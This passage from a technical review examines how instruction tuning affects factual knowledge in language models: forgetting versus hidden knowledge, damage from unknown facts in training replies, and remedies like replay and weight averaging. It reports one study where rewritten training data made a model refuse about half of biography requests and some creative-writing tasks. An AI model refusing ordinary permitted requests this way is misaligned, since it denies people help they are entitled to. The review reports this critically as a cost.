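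Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, used a setup closer to how assistants are made. They tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on Alpaca's general instructions for ten epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they briefly trained a copy of the model on about 40,000 web passages, which together had about as many tokens as one epoch of the instruction data. They wanted to readapt the model to ordinary web text without teaching it new facts, so they chose passages that Llama could already predict well and had probably seen in pretraining.

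This treatment made every copy of the 7-billion-parameter model about as good as the base model at predicting other web text. Its effect on MMLU and ARC scores depended on how long the tuning had lasted.

| Model | Early copies after web text | Later copies after web text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Near or above the base model's scores | Below the base model's scores after about four epochs |
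| Llama 2 13B | Near or above the base model's scores | Below the base model's scores after about two epochs |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that early losses are "pseudo forgetting" and later ones "actual forgetting". The evidence for pseudo forgetting is stronger. If a little web text restores a score, the tuned model must have kept most of what the test required, though some of the passages could have contained a few of the answers. If the score stays low, the model may have lost facts, or it may need more web text than it received. Every copy got the same amount, however long it had been tuned.

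The losses were also small. The smaller model's plotted MMLU scores were all between about 41% and 47%, and the larger model's between about 51% and 55%. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they could have missed larger losses in recall.

Four epochs of Alpaca is about 208,000 examples, counting repeats. That is not an extreme amount of training, since Ouyang and colleagues used the same number for InstructGPT, in 16 passes through 13,000 prompts. If the turning point in Llama 2 is real, developers could plausibly reach it by accident.

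### Tracing a fact inside the model

It is also possible to compare what happens inside two models before they answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a network influence an answer. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers gave the models short statements to label TRUE or FALSE, after four labelled examples, and proceeded as follows:

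1. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved all the hidden states.
2. They ran it on a matching false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", which has a different city in the same position.
3. They ran the false statement again, but replaced a single hidden state with the one from the same layer and position in the true run.
4. They measured how strongly the model now favoured TRUE, using $\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$. A high value meant that the replaced state carried information that mattered to the answer.
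5. They repeated this for every layer and position, and averaged the results over many pairs of statements.

The result is a map of where the information has an effect. On seven sets of statements, the maps for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998 with those for two tuned versions, one trained only with SFT and the other Meta's finished assistant. The researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which probably raised these correlations because places that mattered little in both models then matched exactly. Individual places still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

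Du and colleagues also moved hidden states between the base and tuned models. Moving them from the base model to the tuned model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the tuned model still uses the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones.

These results fit the idea that facts survive tuning, but they are weak evidence about facts a model no longer gives. The statements are easy, such as which country a city is in or whether one number is larger than another, and labelling them tests recognition rather than recall. Two models can also store facts about cities in the same place even if one has lost the facts about many obscure cities.

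A hidden state taken from the base model may already contain the information that Paris is in France. If the tuned model answers correctly after receiving that state, this shows that it can use the information, but not that it could have retrieved it from its own weights.

Causal tracing also works badly on answers that a model has lost. In one test, an SFT-tuned Mistral model labelled most false statements TRUE, and the correlation with its base model fell to −0.08. The researchers reasonably set this result aside, because almost any replacement seemed to produce the answer TRUE. But if the method needs a model that answers well, it can't determine what happened to the lost answers.

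Comparing the weights directly has a similar limit. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) found that instruction tuning mostly stretched and rotated the existing structure of the base model's weight matrices. This suggests that tuning reuses what pretraining built. But even a small rotation could change which name a model gives, so the overall structure reveals little about whether individual facts survive.

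### Facts that models rank correctly but don't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for individual facts that a model holds but doesn't give. They define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs made of one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$. If $S$ is some way of scoring answers, the degree of knowledge is

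$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)]$$

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to judge from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than any external score does, the model has hidden knowledge.

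One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, for eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's output probabilities were highest for BMW and ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked the correct answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

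Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

If a model can hold an answer that it doesn't produce in 1,000 attempts, the Gemma 3 assistant may still have held the many lake areas that were missing from about a dozen samples. But the probe study tested three assistants without comparing them with their base versions, so it shows that hidden facts exist, but not that tuning hid them. Running the probe on both versions of a model, with questions that only the base version answers correctly, would be a much better test.

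Chen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, using output probabilities instead of a probe. On a matched set of TriviaQA questions, the tuned model's exact-match score fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. Yet at the point where an answer should begin, the first token of the right answer was the model's top choice almost as often as before tuning, even though the model often began its reply with something else.

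### Evidence that some facts really go

Even the experiments that recovered the most facts didn't recover all of them. After Palit and colleagues removed the common shift, the slow decline continued. They attribute this decline to changes that affect each fact separately, which their edit couldn't reverse.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar sequence with an invented grammar that allowed several interchangeable ways of expressing each symbol. They tuned a model on text that used only some of these expressions. The model soon stopped producing the missing ones but could still interpret them when they appeared in its input. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a model trained on two languages and then tuned on one.

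They also measured how the two losses depend on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{stops producing}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{stops understanding}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

With a learning rate ten times lower, the model takes about ten times as many steps to stop producing the missing expressions but a hundred times as many to stop understanding them. If facts behave the same way, short and gentle tuning would mostly make them harder to reach, while long or aggressive tuning would erase them. This evidence concerns rules of grammar rather than facts, but Zhang and colleagues' results with Llama 2 also fit this account. So does Dou and colleagues' experiment, in which a model trained on three million examples of other tasks did not regain its closed-book scores after practice at answering questions.

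A fact can also be partly erased. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. When the model had learned a fact from one repeated statement but later failed every question about it, the sentence still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained. For example, if training had raised a sentence's probability from one in a million to one in ten, keeping 69% of the gain in log-probability would leave it at about 0.3%. The sentence would be nearly 3,000 times as likely as before training, but about 35 times less likely than just afterwards. What remained of forgotten facts was too weak to produce the right answers, and the model most often gave the newest fact it had learned instead.

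Rare facts should be the most vulnerable, because a model probably stores them more weakly, and some results suggest that they are. Chen and colleagues' medical tuning removed 40% of the base model's score on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, compared with 32% of its score on TriviaQA. Gemma 3 likewise lost far more facts about exact areas than about well-known borders. But Chen and colleagues examined individual failures only on TriviaQA, and the experiments with invented people used facts that the model had learned almost perfectly. None of these studies sorted real facts by how often they occur in pretraining text and compared how many of each kind were recovered. Without that comparison, a high average recovery rate can't rule out that tuning erased many obscure facts.

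Current evidence suggests that most answers lost in a sudden drop after light tuning are probably still in the model but harder to reach, especially if the tuning also changed the format of the answers. Erasure is more likely after longer training, and most likely when the loss persists after new prompts, worked examples and brief retraining.

### Why the difference matters to a developer

A person who asks who designed the lighthouse gets the same wrong name, "Tom Ferrand", whether the correct one has been erased or is only harder to reach. Rewording the question might bring out a hidden fact, but the person would first have to suspect that the answer was wrong, and then have some way to tell which of the two answers to believe. Both kinds of loss therefore count equally in a measure of the assistant's reliability in ordinary use.

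How a developer can restore lost answers depends on whether the facts are still in the model. If they are, a better prompt, a few worked examples or a short round of training on unrelated questions may restore thousands of answers at once. If they aren't, the developer has to supply them again by training on text that contains them, connecting the assistant to a search tool, or going back to an earlier copy of the model. A developer who misjudges which case applies may pay for a lot of unnecessary training or spend weeks on prompts that can't work.

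The distinction also matters when a developer wants a model to forget something, such as private or dangerous information. Gekhman and colleagues warn that hidden knowledge may surface unexpectedly. A model that no longer gives someone's home address in ordinary tests may still give it after a different prompt or a little further training, so the developer needs more than a wrong answer to show that the address has been erased.

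## What in the training data does the harm

To prevent these losses instead of repairing them, a developer needs to know what in the training data causes them. An example reply such as "Great question! Marta Quill designed it" teaches the model both a chatty manner and a fact. If the manner causes the losses, making a model chatty will always make it lose some knowledge. If the losses come from teaching facts that the base model didn't know, a developer can keep the manner and change the facts in the example replies.

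### How an unknown fact can teach guessing

Suppose the base model never saw the Port Ellery lighthouse in pretraining. Training can lower the loss on Quill's name by making the model memorise it, or by teaching the model to give a plausible name whenever a question concerns an unfamiliar lighthouse. Giving plausible names lowers the loss on all such examples at once, but it also produces hallucinations, because the model will later name a designer for lighthouses it knows nothing about.

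Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a "blind guess". It is the single distribution of replies that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the example reply to question $i$. With the usual fine-tuning loss, the best blind guess gives each reply a probability equal to its frequency in the data. If 40 of 100 unfamiliar lighthouse questions have the reply "Ines Dahl", that guess gives Dahl's name a probability of 0.4.

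Kang and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions. In one version of the data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's answers moved towards the spread of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions. On TriviaQA, a model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions also did so on unfamiliar test questions. A model trained on just as many of these replies, but given regardless of whether the question was familiar, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

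This explains why a tuned model invents answers to questions that its base version couldn't answer either, but not yet why tuning would make a model get questions wrong that it used to get right.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) looked for that kind of loss in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used short questions about Wikidata facts, such as where a place is or who someone married. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples. They recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, then sorted the questions into four categories.

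| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

"Unknown" is an approximation, because a model may encode a fact that it fails to give in 170 attempts. The approximation seems good, since the tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

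Gekhman and colleagues then tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the copies trained on more unknown facts had lost more accuracy. A simple equation describes the pattern:

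$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with this mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Copies trained on a single category show which facts suffered:

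| Trained only on | All test questions, best point → 50 passes | Highly known test questions, best point → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model missed almost half of the questions it had once answered correctly with every prompt. The same amount of training on known facts, in the same format, did almost no harm. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't by itself destroy knowledge. But 50 passes is far more than developers normally use, and the damage to well-known facts was small at the best stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and they didn't investigate whether it had forgotten the answers or merely stopped giving them.

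They also replaced the answers to the unknown half of the mixture with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model attempted then stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it. But at the best stopping point the model attempted only 59% of all questions, so it got about 36% of them right overall, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers.

### More examples, lower scores

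In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models lost knowledge after a single pass through the training data. They tuned five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. Their training questions came from the same collection and were about locations, such as capitals and birthplaces. They wrote 21 sentence openings for each kind of fact, sampled ten completions of each, and grouped the facts by the share of completions that were right.

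Llama 3's accuracy peaked at 240 training questions. Llama 2's accuracy also rose and then fell, but it peaked at different numbers of questions. Accuracy was up to 14 points lower with 1,920 questions, but that gap reflects both the number of questions and how well the model already knew the facts, because it compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, accuracy fell 8.9 points when the training data grew from 240 to 1,920 unknown facts, and less than 2 points for the same increase in partly known facts.

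The table shows this model's accuracy after 1,920 questions. The average weights five groups of test facts equally, sorted the same way as the training facts.

| Completions right for the training facts | Average | Barely known test facts | Best-known test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.47 | 16.07 | 83.46 |
| Up to a quarter | 52.69 | 40.12 | 84.22 |
| A quarter to a half | 57.53 | 36.56 | 90.71 |
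| A half to three quarters | 55.15 | 27.20 | 91.66 |
| More than three quarters | 53.93 | 24.26 | 93.19 |

Training on partly known facts gave the best average, 12 points above training on unknown ones. The gap was 7 points for the best-known facts and 20 for the barely known ones. Part of this gap is probably a missed benefit rather than damage, because practising on faintly known facts may help a model recall others like them, and unknown facts offer no such practice. Gekhman and colleagues saw a similar gap at their best stopping point, before the model had learned many unknown facts. Ye and colleagues don't report scores for the untuned models, so the two effects are hard to separate. The 8.9-point fall with unknown facts is clearer evidence of damage.

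Harm can also begin before the model has learned much. After one pass over 1,920 unknown facts, the 8-billion-weight model could answer only 17% of the questions it had just trained on. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports the same sequence in a different setting, where training on new individuals caused recall of earlier ones to collapse within a few hundred steps, when the model had still learned very little about the new ones. So Gekhman and colleagues' equation, in which harm depends on how many unknown facts the model has learned, doesn't hold everywhere.

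The amount of post-training doesn't determine the outcome either. Meta's chat version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 53.83 on this test, well above the copy trained on 1,920 unknown facts, although Meta had trained it on far more data. Gekhman and colleagues mention that Llama 3's developers tried to keep their instruction examples consistent with what the base model knew.

### Undoing most of the change

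Ye and colleagues measured how tuning changed the model's predictions for the first token of its answers to the best-known test questions. Base models often put a filler word such as "the" there, which would dominate the comparison, so the researchers compared only the tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They converted each model's scores for those ten tokens into probabilities that add up to 1, then calculated the KL divergence of the tuned model's probabilities from the base model's. The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 questions, then rose again, most steeply with unknown and barely known facts. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the change in predictions caused the errors, because a model's predictions must change for it to start getting questions wrong that it used to get right.

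Their next experiment intervened on the weights. They ranked every weight by its relative change, $|s - p|/|p|$, where $p$ is its value before tuning and $s$ its value afterwards. They then reset the most-changed weights to their old values. These are the average scores of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 after training on 1,920 questions:

| Weights reset | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on partly known facts | Trained on best-known facts |
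|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96 | 58.80 | 55.22 |
| 1% | 46.73 | 59.85 | 55.88 |
| 20% | 54.81 | 62.21 | 58.66 |
| 40% | 55.44 | 59.97 | 56.50 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 1.62 | 0.60 |

Resetting 20% of the weights undid more than 90% of the total relative change and raised all three scores. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary for improving knowledge. That figure depends on measuring each change relative to the weight's starting value. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 1.0 to 1.1 has a relative change of 0.1, although it moved 500 times as far. Much of the 90% may therefore consist of tiny movements in weights near zero.

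The method is also fragile. Resetting 40% of the weights ruined two other copies, trained on facts from the remaining groups. The collapse at 60% probably happened because the model could no longer respond to the question format, since its score on school maths problems also fell to zero. A loss of facts is an unlikely cause, because resetting all the weights would give back the base model. Resetting also restores whatever facts the base model held in those weights, so a recovery can't show whether tuning had erased the facts or hidden them. It does show that much of the harm came from changes that the model didn't need for answering questions.

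All of this training used bare factual questions with answers of a few words, so it provides a lot of evidence about which facts do harm but none about the effects of conversational training.

### Wrong answers that do less harm than right ones

If the harm comes from a mismatch with the model's existing knowledge, then training on a false answer the model already gives should do less harm than training on a true answer it doesn't give. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning or Self-aligning?* with multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They picked questions that a base model got wrong, then trained one copy on the correct answers and another on the model's own wrong answers. Both copies were trained on the same questions, along with an equal amount of general instruction data.

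The copy trained on wrong answers scored higher than the copy trained on correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons, covering four base models, four fields and three tests. For example, Llama 2 13B scored 49.1% on MMLU subjects outside history after training on its own wrong answers to history questions, and 38.0% after training on the correct answers. A third copy, trained on questions that the base model already got right, scored 51.3%. The harm also shrank when Ren and colleagues put the necessary facts into the prompt, so the model didn't have to supply them from memory.

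This comes close to isolating the effect of the facts, because the form stays the same and only the agreement with the model's beliefs changes. But some scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on answers that look arbitrary to a model may teach it to stop using what it knows when it picks an option, which could lower exam scores without erasing its knowledge.

### Guessing or interference

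Unknown facts could do harm by teaching the model to guess, but they could also interfere with similar facts it already has. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two effects in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Qwen 2.5 1.5B still answered 96% of other well-known questions correctly after they tuned it on 8,000 known facts, but when they added 8,000 unknown facts, it answered 78% correctly by the end of training.

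Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model which country various invented places are in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They argue that if the harm came from learning to state unsupported answers, both kinds of name should cause it. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real, known facts by 39 points when the places had blended names, and by no more than 4 when they had random identifiers. Names that were part blend and part identifier fell in between, and did more harm the more closely the base model's internal representations of them resembled those of real cities.

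Their explanation has the same form as the overlap between gradients that makes one lesson undo another. Learning that new subject $j$ has answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by roughly

$$\Delta s_y(h) \approx \eta \,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle \,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The vectors $k$ are the model's representations of the two subjects, $u$ is the direction of each answer, and $\bar u$ is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model toward answering "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. Learning the same fact about Loc_fcfb46ee produces an equally strong push toward "Greece" but has little effect on the answer for Milan.

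The experiment is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't fully exclude the guessing habit. A model could learn to guess only about strings that look like identifiers, without guessing about real cities, whereas a habit learned on city-like names would spread more easily to real ones. The two mechanisms are also compatible, because blind guessing concerns questions the model couldn't answer in the first place and interference concerns those it could.

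Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the model on 15,000 of Alpaca's general instructions, which is closer to how an assistant is trained. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from about 82% to a peak above 86%, then fell to 2.6 points below where it started. Someone who compared only the first and last models would find a small alignment tax and miss the early gain.

### Rewriting replies to fit the model

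If unknown facts do the damage, removing them from the example replies should help, even when the replies are ordinary assistant prose. Becker and colleagues tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, published in August 2026. Becker and colleagues call the approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits an example reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
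2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

They applied it to 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims remained in the rewritten replies. They then compared models trained on the original and rewritten replies. WildHalu covers 500 varied entities, and the biography test covers the lives of 500 people.

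| Model and training replies | WildHalu, claims supported | Biographies, claims supported | Biographies, number of true claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, rewritten | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 77.9% | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, rewritten | 82.7% | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

The rewritten replies made both models more reliable and less informative. Qwen refused to write half of the biographies, and its readers would get about half as many true claims. Its FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this version of the score treats a refusal as fully correct. The biographies it did write averaged about 52. Even that figure overstates the improvement, because the model mostly refused to write about people on whom the ordinary version hallucinated.

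With the rewritten data, Qwen declined more of the questions that have no valid answer, such as those about invented concepts. The share it declined rose from 44–57% to 64–79%, depending on the test. Qwen also declined more questions that did have an answer. Its average score on general tests of coding, maths, instruction following and truthfulness fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9. The fall in instruction following came entirely from 30 refusals, mostly of creative-writing tasks.

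A further experiment shows more directly that the facts matter. Becker and colleagues kept the prompts, the 1,777 answers and the 302 refusals in the training set, and varied only the share of factual claims that were already part of Qwen's knowledge.

| Known share of factual claims | WildHalu, claims supported | Biographies, claims supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
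| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Replies with half their factual claims unknown did as much harm as replies with all of them unknown. The model learned to refuse from the same 302 refusals only when the other replies contained no unknown claims. This fits Kang and colleagues' account well. In that account, a model learns to refuse when it lacks knowledge if every unfamiliar example ends in a refusal, but it also learns to state unfamiliar facts with confidence if other examples do so. The replies did differ slightly in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the unknown one.

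These results are about hallucination in long answers. Becker and colleagues didn't check whether the models lost facts that the base model could recall, so the study is better evidence for the guessing mechanism than for an alignment tax on knowledge.

### A different suspect

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 on growing portions of a mixture of 326,000 instructions. Scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose at first and fell late in training. The scores still fell when they filtered out low-quality examples or used replay, mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text. They infer that neither poor data nor forgetting is the main cause.

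Instead, they suspect biases in the data, meaning patterns that help to predict these particular replies and nothing else. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine in turn, and measured how much the loss fell on the training data and on the part they had held back:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{train}}}{\Delta L_{\text{held out}}}$$

The ratio of the fall in training loss to the fall in loss on new examples began near 1, so what the model learned applied equally to new examples. It ended near 20, so when the training loss fell by 0.1, the loss on new examples fell by only 0.005. Late in training, the improvement came mainly from rare words and symbols. Fu and colleagues respond by training separate models on parts of the data and averaging their weights.

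Their case against forgetting as the cause is weak. Replaying a sample of pretraining text covers only a small fraction of what the model read, so it could fail to protect most facts even if forgetting were the whole problem. MMLU and BBH are also weak tests of recall. The drop is measured from a peak in the middle of training, and the fully tuned 7-billion-parameter model still scored 49.74 on MMLU, against 45.96 for the base model, so there was no alignment tax on this test in the usual sense.

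The diagnosis by Fu and colleagues may be compatible with the one that blames unknown facts. An unknown name is a rare word that helps to predict one reply and no others, and their ratio picks up such words. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts late, when accuracy on other questions starts to fall. Some of what Fu and colleagues call bias could therefore be unknown facts, and their measurements don't distinguish facts from phrasing.

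### What a test of conversational form would need

Most of these results are compatible. Early in training, a model learns what kind of answer people want, and its scores rise. Later it fits the details of individual training replies. If those include facts it doesn't know, it may learn to guess about unfamiliar subjects and may damage its knowledge of similar ones. The timing is unsettled because some experiments found harm before the model had learned the new facts. The results also don't rule out harm from other peculiarities of the data.

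These studies leave conversational form untested. Gekhman, Ye and Kaplan and their colleagues mainly trained and tested models on short questions. Becker and colleagues used assistant replies throughout. The experiment with warm and cold rewrites varied the manner, but nobody had checked which facts in those conversations the models already knew. Nobody had checked this either for the original ShareGPT replies, which Shi and colleagues found lowered trivia scores. ChatGPT wrote those replies, and it surely stated many facts that a model with 8 billion weights had never firmly learned.

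A clean test would vary form and facts separately, starting from a base model. Suppose the model knows who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery but not who designed the one at Cape Torrin:

| Form of the reply | Known fact (Port Ellery) | Unknown fact (Cape Torrin) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "Marta Quill." | "Ines Dahl." |
| Conversational | "Great question! Marta Quill designed it." | "Great question! Ines Dahl designed it." |

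Researchers would train one copy of the model on each kind of reply. If conversational form harms knowledge, the copy trained on chatty replies with known facts should lose more answers than the copy trained on short replies with known facts. If unknown facts do the harm, both copies trained on them should lose more answers than the copies trained on known facts. The two effects could also combine, since a chatty reply has room for more claims than a short one.

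Rewriting the replies must not add facts, so researchers would have to check the claims again afterwards. Chatty replies contain more tokens, so each fact should appear equally often in every copy's training data, and a further copy should train on short replies padded to the length of the chatty ones with text that is neither friendly nor factual. Researchers would also need to test each copy with the prompt that works best for it.

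The test questions should include facts the base model barely knows. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only on well-known facts preserved other well-known facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 15% to 5%. Unknown facts could not have caused this loss, because the training data contained none, and a test limited to well-known facts would have missed it.

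## What it costs to avoid the loss

The three-weight model could have learned to open with "Great" without losing Quill's name. It lost the name only because training raised the shared weight $c$ along with $a$. If training had raised only $a$, by 4.66, "Great" would have reached the same probability of 0.84 and "Marta" would have stayed at 0.90.

In a real network nobody knows which weights to leave alone, so every remedy protects old abilities indirectly, and most have drawbacks. For example, rewriting replies to fit what the model knows made models more reliable but less informative. The loss was unnecessary if a remedy can preserve knowledge without making the assistant less helpful or skilled.

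### Replaying pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues used replay in the final version of InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, they maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after SFT. The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty. The second part is replay, which favours models that still predict ordinary pretraining text well. The researchers set the strength of replay, $\gamma$, to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes.

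The table shows results for the 175-billion-weight model, prompted without worked examples. The last column gives the share of the gap between GPT-3 and the PPO model that replay closed.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with replay | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.807 | More than all |
| SQuAD v2 | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| French to English | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
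| DROP | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |

With worked examples in the prompt, the replay model scored 33.34 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.27, so even the replay model's poor result on that test was mostly due to prompting. Human raters liked the replies about as much with replay as without it, so most of the loss PPO had caused on these tests was not necessary to make the model helpful. Replay doubled the training time, but the whole reinforcement learning run still took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

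A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, but when the researchers raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on a smaller model, the DROP and SQuAD scores still didn't recover and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on replies to the training prompts, so it does nothing to preserve abilities that those prompts don't use.

TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring recall among InstructGPT's tests, and replay's effect on it depended on the prompt. With replay, the share of true and informative answers fell from 0.752 to 0.689 for one prompt and rose from 0.382 to 0.494 for another. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people tests recall better, and mixing in old questions prevented most of the loss. But those questions, unlike pretraining text, covered a small, closed set of facts.

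### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging doesn't require any pretraining text. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tuned the small model OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT conversations, applied RLHF, and then mixed the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model after SFT and $\theta$ the model after RLHF. Each value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a different averaged model, and plotting the reward of these models against their test scores gives a curve. During RLHF, the reward rose while reading and translation scores kept falling. Scores on commonsense and science questions rose at first and then fell. At a given reward, the averaged models usually scored higher on the tests than models produced by stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, or using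 LoRA.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on the other two groups of tests. Lin and colleagues replayed 400 million tokens, which was four times the number in the RLHF data but only about 0.03% of the pretraining text.

In the three-weight model, averaging the old and new weights would be no better than stopping early, because $a$ and $c$ rise together and averaging only gives models that training had already passed through. Lin and colleagues suggest that in a real network the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that their average can use both. The benefit should be greatest in the lower layers, which handle basic features, such as word meaning, that every task needs. When the researchers averaged only the lowest third of the layers, both the reward and the test scores went up, which is good evidence that there doesn't always have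 to be a trade-off between alignment and older abilities.

They then gave each third of the network its own ratio and tried the method on Zephyr-7B, an assistant trained with DPO. They recommend an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the change in the weights. Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. The gain in win rate is about ten prompts and could be chance, but there is no sign that the assistant became less helpful.

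These tests don't include closed-book questions either. The closest evidence on recall comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that closed-book scores rose when they reset the fifth of a model's weights that had changed most.

Fu and colleagues average several tuned models with one another. They split 326,000 instructions at random into four parts, tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B on each part with LoRA, and took the mean of the four:

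$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 + \theta_4)$$

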